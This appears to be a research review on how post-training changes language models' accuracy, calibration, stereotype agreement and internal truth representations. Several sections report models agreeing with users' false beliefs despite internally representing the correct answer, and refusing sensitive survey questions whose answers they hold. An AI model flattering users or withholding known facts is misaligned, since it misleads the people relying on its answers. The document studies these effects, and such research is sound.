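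Even the share of women is only indirect evidence about facts, because a story isn't a claim about the whole workforce. Gadhia and colleagues treat the labor statistics as a point of reference, not as a target that models should match. They found that post-training moved the model's default character further from the typical worker. Researchers could test whether it also moved the model's stated figures by having all four checkpoints complete a sentence such as "The percentage of carpenters who are women is".

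### Truthfulness after training on human preferences

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) compares models' answers with an answer key instead of a labor survey. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat popular falsehoods. The researchers did their own post-training on four base models, three sizes of Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. These models date from 2023 and are obsolete, but the researchers had an advantage over most comparisons of released models because they knew exactly which data they had used and could test each model before and after every stage.

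The data, from the AI company Anthropic, consists of about 100,000 prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred for its helpfulness or harmlessness. Li and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then trained one copy of each resulting model with DPO and another with the RLHF algorithm PPO.

On average across the four models and both methods, the number of correct answers on TruthfulQA fell by 25% in relative terms, as it would if accuracy dropped from 36% to 27%. Each question had four or five options, so random guessing would get 20–25% right. Most of the fall came during SFT, not during the preference optimization that followed.

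The prompt format is unlikely to explain the fall in scores after post-training. The base models already repeated one of the listed options, as the prompt asked, in 92% to 100% of cases. If the format had lowered the base models' scores, post-training should have raised them.

The same training made the models much more likely to agree with stereotypes. Li and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotypes about 24 groups of people, such as a claim that members of a racial group are drug addicts. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly during SFT. The researchers suspect sycophancy, since people who rate answers for helpfulness may prefer an assistant that agrees with the user.

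Here, training on data meant to teach both harmlessness and helpfulness made models more likely to endorse insulting falsehoods about groups. Critics of safety training usually fear the reverse, that post-training teaches a model to deny unwelcome facts about groups.

But the stereotype result may only reflect a greater tendency to say "yes". In the same study, the researchers also described 983 morally wrong actions and asked whether each was wrong. The share of "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, which they count as a large improvement in ethics. The right answer was always "yes" on this test and always "no" on the stereotype test. A model that had only become more inclined to say "yes" would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced, which is the pattern they found.

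Post-training may have shifted the models' criterion without changing their sensitivity. Adding harmless actions to one test and true statements about groups to the other would show whether it did. The TruthfulQA result doesn't have this problem, because its questions had no fixed "yes" or "no" answer.

Li and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to particular training examples by estimating how much each one pushed the model towards its new answers. In one exchange they single out as harmful, someone asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and one reply is that some stereotypes are well-founded. Such examples are a plausible cause, but the researchers did not retrain the models without them. They also expect larger models to show similar trends, but that is not a safe assumption for assistants that went through far more careful post-training.

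### Questions on which groups really differ

TruthfulQA mostly concerns myths, whereas people suspect assistants of softening unflattering facts, such as a difference in crime or poverty rates between two groups. Two studies from 2025 test models on such differences directly.

In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 19 US statistics on the economy, society and health from sources such as the Census Bureau and the FBI. They asked six assistants which gender, and which of four racial groups, had the highest or lowest rate for each.

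| Model | Correct on gender | Correct on race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7% | 47.2% |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did well on questions about gender and badly on those about race. The table does not establish that this was reluctance to state facts about race. Questions about race had four options instead of two. Huang, Yan and colleagues also point out that organizations define racial groups differently, so some answers may be right by one agency's definition and wrong by another's. An answer counts as wrong whether the model softened it or didn't know the fact, and the scores do not show whether the errors favored any particular group. With at most 38 questions on each subject,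 a few doubtful items could change a score noticeably.

The study also includes a proof that factuality and fairness conflict, which could seem to mean that a fair assistant must get facts wrong. The proof is narrower than that. It measures diversity by how evenly a model spreads its answers over *k* groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, its diversity score can be at most

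[−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / log k.

When accuracy *a* is 1, this limit on diversity is 0, because only one group has the highest poverty rate and a model that always answers correctly always names that group. At *a* = 1/*k*, the accuracy of random guessing among *k* options, the limit is 1. With two options and 95% accuracy, it is about 0.29.

The conflict therefore arises only if someone wants varied answers to a question with one right answer. Huang, Yan and colleagues do not want that. They tested fairness with questions about individuals instead. In one example, a security guard must judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a theft. On such questions the model should not pick someone by race or gender, regardless of the statistics. GPT-4o averaged 97.3 out of 100 for fairness on these questions and still answered most of the statistical questions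 correctly.

The 97.3 is less impressive because the scoring is generous. A model that answered "male" to every question would get full marks because it treats "highest" and "lowest" alike. But the proof allows a model to report the statistics accurately without applying them to strangers.

### Instructions that reverse correct answers

The second study, *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence of how a correct answer can turn into a false one. It uses eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In each set, the answer depends on the group for only half the questions. Four sets are factual and cover religion by country, over-representation in US occupations, cases where American law allows different treatment, and religious persecution as grounds for asylum. The other four are about values, such as which of two insults does more harm.

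Every question has three options: one group, the other group, or no difference between them. The main score, called difference awareness, is the share of correct answers on the questions with a real difference. A second score, contextual awareness, asks how often a model is right to name a group at all:

contextual awareness = correct answers on the questions with a real difference / (those correct answers + answers that name a group when there is no difference).

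Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups really differ, and wrongly names a group on 200 of the questions where they don't. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero for difference awareness, and its contextual awareness would be undefined because it would never name a group.

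A model that always treats groups identically would do very well on most fairness tests. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks and found that 32 of them reward identical treatment. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular tests of that kind, but rarely reached 0.75 on the team's new tests, which measure whether models recognize differences between groups. This suggests one way well-meant post-training could damage accuracy. Developers who choose training data by its effect on the older tests would not penalize a model for denying real differences, and might penalize it for recognizing them.

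The researchers then tested three large assistants with four prompt instructions meant to reduce bias, including one stating that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on questions about values but also on factual ones. In one example, a model correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation. After an instruction to be fair, it answered that neither men nor women were.

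This is a clear case of factual distortion. The question has a known answer, the model had it right, and the error goes in a predictable direction, towards "no difference". It is also closer to what critics of safety training have in mind than the FaithConflict experiment, where Zahraei and colleagues mostly tested whether models would pass on false claims. The asylum questions were an exception, in that the instructions tended to help, perhaps because they made the model more willing to grant that one group had a case instead of denying both.

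However, the distortion came from the prompt rather than from training, since the instruction did not change the model's weights. A developer who puts similar wording in an assistant's standing instructions could cause the same errors without any post-training. Training on examples that follow such an instruction could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

Wang, Phan and colleagues suspect post-training for another reason. Among the ten models they tested, those with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness, so something other than knowledge seems to limit difference awareness. This is hard to check because their scoring counts naming the wrong group and denying any difference as the same mistake. A model that didn't know the facts would make both errors, while one that had learned to be reluctant to acknowledge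 differences would mostly make the second.

Neither this study nor *FACT-OR-FAIR* tested a matched pair. All 16 entries in their two lists of language models are post-trained, so the studies measure the final error, P − t, but not how much of it the base model already had. Several of those models have public base versions, which would make the missing comparison fairly easy to run. The closest existing comparison is the benchmark of US population statistics by Plečko and colleagues, on which the post-trained models did at least as well as their base models. This is evidence against the idea that post-training generally makes models less accurate on sensitive statistics, although better overall scores could hide a slant on a few topics.

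### Accuracy on ordinary facts

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training made models worse at trivia. It tested five matched pairs of base and post-trained models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families on 22,267 factual questions.

| Pair | Correct, base | Correct, post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | −10.7 pp |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | −8.0 pp |
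| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | −9.7 pp |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | −10.1 pp |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | −7.6 pp |

A drop this large in all five pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. But the base models' prompts included worked examples of questions and answers, while the post-trained models' prompts used their chat templates, so the difference in format may explain part of the drop. The scoring rule also counted any answer without an accepted name as an error, including refusals and "I don't know".

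The researchers focused mainly on confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. These became 10 to 35 times more common after post-training. To see whether the chat template was responsible, they also tested three pairs by giving the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how much of the increase remained.

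| Pair | Base | Post-trained, same prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

Huang, Li and colleagues found that with identical prompts, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common in the post-trained models as in the base models, so the change in the weights clearly matters. But in two of the three pairs, most of the increase disappeared when the template was removed, so their counts don't support their conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase.

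Later stages of post-training may repair some of the damage. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measured how many claims in Olmo 3 7B's longer factual answers had support. The DPO checkpoint made more supported claims than the SFT checkpoint, though it also refused more often. RLVR then raised the share of claims that had support. The same model's fictional workers had drifted away from the labor statistics, so a model can become more accurate in general and still move further from the figures on one subject.

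The same study also fine-tuned the Olmo 3 base model on answers adapted to what the model already knew. After SFT alone, this version had a higher share of supported claims than any official checkpoint. The result fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that fine-tuning does most harm when it teaches unfamiliar facts. It also suggests that some of the loss in accuracy comes from the choice of training answers, and that developers could avoid that loss.

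None of this shows a slant, since trivia questions about films, places and authors have no uncomfortable answers. But about two-thirds of the confident errors recurred with the same false name when Huang, Li and colleagues asked ten more times, so repeating the question would not expose those errors.

### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why this pattern should be general. If a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could predict its training text better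 by lowering the probability of its top answer whenever it is 70% confident, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to write, so the theory covers direct answers better than long reasoning. Preference optimization does not reward accurate prediction of text, so nothing in it keeps the model calibrated. In more than 650 tests by the researchers, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In one series built on Mistral 7B, the SFT version remained fairly well calibrated and the DPO version did not.

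In the trivia test, the Mistral base model was at least 95% confident in 2,475 answers, and 4% of those were wrong. Its post-trained version was that confident in 5,499 answers, and 25% of those were wrong. Someone who used the model's confidence to decide which figures to check would miss far more errors after post-training, even if the two models had been equally accurate overall.

A well-calibrated base model can still be untruthful, because pretraining trains it to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 80% of the pages that discuss a myth repeat it as fact. A model that gives the myth a probability of 80% predicts those pages well, so pretraining won't correct it. Calibration tests that use trivia questions won't reveal the problem, since most pages answer those questions correctly.

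Calibration is also an average over many questions. If a model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, even if all 20 errors overstate the share of men in some occupation. Poor calibration does not prove distortion, either. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model could avoid false statements about rare facts only by giving up calibration, for example by answering "I don't know" whenever it was unsure.

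Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the training text as separate from errors about rare facts, and cite evidence that post-training reduces some of the copied ones, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the models that Li and colleagues trained got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. Both findings may be right. Kalai and colleagues cite work on large commercial models, whose developers could afford to collect answers that correct popular myths. Li and colleagues trained much smaller models on general-purpose preferences, which nobody had selected for truth. If that difference explains the conflict, post-training will make a widely repeated error less common only when the answers the model learns from correct that error.

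## Whether post-trained models lose the facts or withhold them

When a post-trained model gets a fact wrong that its base model got right, post-training may have damaged the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in the model but no longer determine the answer. Either would explain why the post-trained Mistral 7B scored 10.7 percentage points lower on trivia questions than its base model. The second case can be called "withholding", though the word doesn't imply any intention here. The difference matters because developers could fix a withheld fact by changing how the model answers, but would have to teach it a lost one again.

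Researchers can rarely tell from a post-trained model's answers alone whether it has lost a fact or is withholding it. If they have the weights, they can also compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, with those of its base model.

### Finding a direction in one model and testing it in the other

For every token, each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To look for a representation of truth, they give the model many true and false statements and record its activations at the last token of each. They then calculate

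truth direction = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

The method scores a new statement by multiplying its activation by this direction, number by number, and adding the results. In an invented model with only two numbers per token, suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). The truth direction is then (2, −1), so the true average scores 5 and the false average scores 0. A new statement at (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is above the halfway point of 2.5, so the method classifies it as true. Researchers call such a classifier a probe.

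To compare a base model with its post-trained version, researchers find a direction in the base model's activations that separates true from false statements, then test it on the post-trained model's activations. If it still separates them, post-training has kept the distinction in much the same form. If it fails but a new direction found in the post-trained model works, the information is still there but represented differently. If no direction works, the information may be gone, or the model may represent it in a way this simple method can't detect.

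A probe shows only that researchers can read information from the activations. To test whether that information affects the output, they change the activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes.

### What carries over from the base model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base, SFT-only and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models had to label simple statements about subjects such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary as "TRUE" or "FALSE".

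They began by locating the knowledge. In one kind of test, they ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that differed only in the city. They then ran the false statement again, but replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the matching one from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that location carried relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every token and layer mapped the knowledge.

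The maps of the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. The SFT versions gave similar results, except on one dataset where the Mistral SFT model labeled most false statements as true. The agreement about which layers matter is more informative than the agreement about which tokens matter, some of which was inevitable. The two city statements differ only in the name of the city, so in any model the relevant information has to start at that name and reach the last token, where the model answers.

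Du and colleagues also copied activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

The truth direction carried over well. The next table shows how accurately probes classified statements in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, so a probe could not score well just by learning about one subject.

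| Test statements | Base model, own probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On average, the base model's probe classified the Instruct model's activations slightly better than the Instruct model's own probe did (93.2% against 92.7%). Du and colleagues also added each model's direction to the Instruct model's activations or subtracted it. The base model's direction moved the answers 66% to 90% of the way to the opposite label, and the Instruct model's own direction moved them 62% to 88%.

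Refusal was different, because the base model's refusal direction had little in common with the Instruct model's. Adding its own refusal direction made the Instruct model refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But the base model's direction still made the SFT model refuse 85% of the time. Kissane and colleagues had found that a refusal direction transfers between base and chat models, but mainly from the chat model to the base. Du and colleagues tested transfer from the base model, so the two results are compatible.

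"Entropy neurons" make a model more or less certain without changing which word it ranks first. The base and post-trained models studied had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties. These neurons therefore don't explain why post-trained models are often overconfident, and the cause remains unknown.

On simple facts, post-training seems to leave the knowledge and the truth direction largely intact while changing refusal. This supports the idea that many errors after post-training come from how the model answers. But the truth direction represents the difference between true and false statements in general, so post-training could move a particular statement from the true side to the false side without changing the direction. These datasets contain undisputed facts, such as the location of Paris, so they can't show whether this happens with sensitive ones.

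### Survey answers that models refuse to give

Cultural attitudes are a harder test, because safety training directly affects how models discuss some of them. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The main claim of their paper, *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (first titled *The Alignment Veto*), is that safety training blocks accurate answers that a model already represents internally.

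The researchers sorted the questions into three tiers by how likely safety training was to affect the answers.

| Tier | Questions | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 47 | The importance of family, leisure |
| Moderate | 788 | Political participation, economic views |
| Sensitive | 29 | Homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality, religious tolerance |

Some prompts asked the question directly, some told the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, and others asked how an average citizen would respond. The last kind is close to a factual question, because the survey supplies the average. The score for each answer was

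accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option).

If the survey average is 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the accuracy is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. For each refusal, the researchers calculated the average answer implied by the model's first-token probabilities for the valid options. On sensitive questions, these withheld answers had an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 post-trained models.

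This is evidence that a model that refuses a question doesn't necessarily lack the answer, but the advantage of the withheld answers is small. The difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it was 0.025 when the researchers compared refused and answered cases of the same question. The advantage disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive, although the spread of the withheld answers still resembled the survey responses more closely than the spread of the given answers did. Zahraei and colleagues think it disappeared because safety training targets only a narrow set of topics.

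The refused and answered cases also differ in which countries they cover. Models were most accurate about Palestine, and they refused questions about it more often than about any other country. If that accuracy has nothing to do with refusal, questions about Palestine would still raise the average accuracy of the refused cases.

Reading an answer from the first token is also risky, as the earlier comparisons with written answers showed. When the models did answer, their most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time, but a refusal contains no written answer to check against. In a test on one model, reversing the option labels changed the accuracy of individual questions by an average of 0.147, about six times the difference in accuracy between refused and answered cases. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only from averages over many questions. Mistakes in identifying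 refusals are a smaller concern. Human annotators found a real answer in 27% of a sample of supposed refusals, but excluding the doubtful cases slightly increased the difference, to 0.030.

Only three of the 26 models were base models, and the study tested their answers but did not probe their internal activations. The best comparison across training stages is for Olmo 3 32B when prompted to imagine being a citizen.

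| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final model | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Accuracy rose between SFT and DPO and then stayed almost the same, even as refusals rose. If safety training had erased the model's knowledge of these attitudes, accuracy should have fallen. For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, accuracy also rose on the cases that all four versions answered, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO, so that gain did not come from later versions refusing the questions they would have got wrong. But the base model's low score may reflect difficulty with the question format, so the table is better evidence about the later stages than about *P* − *B*.

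Withholding also explains only some of the failures. Of the 29 sensitive questions, models often refused 11 but were accurate when they answered. They answered another nine readily but inaccurately, mostly questions about gender equality, and handled the remaining nine well. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, however, refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones.

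Zahraei and colleagues also trained probes to predict how attitudes differ between countries. In seven post-trained models, the probes worked to some extent in the early layers but did worse than a constant guess in the last ones. The researchers think post-training may partly reverse the cultural information in those last layers. That would be closer to erasing the information than withholding it, though they accept that both may happen. But a failed prediction doesn't show that the information has been reversed, and without probes of the base models, it is unclear whether post-training caused the failure.

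### Balanced text and partisan activations

In *The Neutral Mask*, the political scientist Wendy Tam looks for the same separation between what a model represents and what it writes, this time on American politics. Tam used 190,491 posts by members of Congress to find a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences to the Instruct model and its base model and scored both models' activations along this direction.

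The base model often wrote in a partisan voice, and the side it took depended on the prompt. It called abortion access a right in one completion and Medicare for All a disaster in another. The Instruct model wrote balanced text for every political prompt. Post-training cut the range of scores by more than three-quarters, from 1.753 to 0.399.

Tam also split the activations into thousands of features and identified five that responded to recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or support for progressive laws. These five were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model, although the Instruct model's activations still contained the direction that separates the parties. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model writes, and that the model's neutrality may therefore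 be fragile.

The evidence that the structure stayed "intact" is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Tam found the direction in the Instruct model, then applied it to the base model, and warns in a footnote that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. The two ranges show that the activations became more alike along one direction, but that direction may mean something different in each model. Du and colleagues avoided this problem when studying the truth direction, because they also found it separately in the base model and checked that it transferred. *The Neutral Mask* has no equivalent check and covers only one matched pair.

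The direction also shows that the Instruct model can tell Republican from Democratic text. A model can do this without having a hidden political opinion, just as a historian can recognize propaganda without believing it. A model needs some representation of both sides to write balanced answers, so finding such a representation is not evidence that the balance is insincere.

In one example that involves a fact, the base model's text about abortion access included the claim that 87% of US counties have no abortion provider, while the Instruct model began a neutral summary of the arguments. Leaving out a statistic is not a false statement, and the Instruct model might well give the same figure if asked. The omission therefore doesn't show that the model lost the figure, but the activations don't show that it still has it either.

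### Errors that follow a user's opinion

A fact can also fail to reach the output because another signal overrides it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* shows how this can happen when a model agrees with a user's mistake. In the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the ten attention heads (parts of the attention layers) that did most to retrieve the answer had average effects of 0.118 and 0.117, on a scale where 1 would fully restore the original answer. The ten heads that did most to carry the user's stated opinion had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the Instruct model. Most of these heads already had some effect in the base model, so post-training strengthened an existing mechanism and left retrieval nearly unchanged. Gupta and colleagues attribute more of the effect to post-training, because the four base models that rarely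 followed misleading cues also had only a weak trace of them in their activations. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers that a cue could overturn rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning, the largest change at any stage.

### Whether the model uses what researchers can read

All of these comparisons depend on inferring what a model knows from what researchers can read in its activations. But a probe can find information there that the model does not use when it answers.

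*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds, and found a general direction that separated true from false in all five. Adding this direction to the model's activations slightly worsened its answers, while adding directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. The general direction may therefore play no part in producing true answers, even though it is easy to detect.

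*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that strengthening a truth direction in Google's Gemma 3 made the model's answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. So a direction that affects accuracy in one setting may have little influence in another.

Du and colleagues partly answer this objection because their truth direction changed the model's answers, which is much better evidence than a probe alone. But their task asked for the words "TRUE" and "FALSE", and a direction that controls the choice between two labels may not control which percentage a model writes. Adding a large artificial signal can also change an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

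Probes may also detect something other than truth, because the true statements in simple datasets are usually the ones a reader would expect. Ying and colleagues separated truth from expectation by prompting the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones. Probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than guessing in this setting, or in cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

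Post-training made probes trained on the other kinds of truth transfer less well to those cases of agreement. The researchers measured how often a probe ranked a random honest answer above a random dishonest one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 in the post-trained 70B and 0.59 in the post-trained 8B.

Post-training seems to preserve the truth direction for plain facts, but it changes how the model represents false answers that a user wants to hear, which limits how far the results of Du and colleagues apply. Sensitive statistics could follow either pattern. If a model softens a figure because raters preferred the softer version, the error may be more like agreeing with a user than getting a city's location wrong.

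Results from small models also may not apply to large ones. *The Neutral Mask*, the study of opinion heads and the main experiments by Du and colleagues all used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading assistants. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly to a user's false belief. The median overlap was 67%, and it did not clearly decline with model size.

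Pandey also compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model with newer post-training. The newer model agreed with users' errors about a tenth as often, but the overlap between the two groups of heads was still 71%, down from 79%. So a larger model's behavior can change a great deal while this internal structure stays mostly the same. But both models are post-trained, so the comparison doesn't show what the base model was like. Outside researchers can't make any of these comparisons for the leading commercial assistants, because the companies don't publish the weights.

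### A test for sensitive statistics

Researchers could apply the same methods to a softened figure. Suppose again that men make up 88% of an occupation, the base model writes 88% and the post-trained model writes 70%. They would give each model the sentences "About 88% of these workers are men" and "About 70% of these workers are men", then check which sentence scores higher on a truth direction.

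| Higher score in the base model | Higher score in the post-trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | The post-trained model still represents the true figure but doesn't write it |
| 88% | 70% | Post-training changed what the model represents as true |
| 88% | Neither | Post-training weakened the knowledge, or the probe no longer works |

Researchers would first need to show that the probe can distinguish right from wrong percentages on dull subjects, because a probe trained on statements about cities might not detect the difference between 88% and 70%.

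If the true figure scored higher in both models, the next step would be to copy activations from the base model into the post-trained one while it answers the question. If the figure it wrote then moved from 70% back towards 88%, and its answer for a dull statistic stayed the same, that would be good evidence that post-training had changed how the model uses the fact without erasing it.
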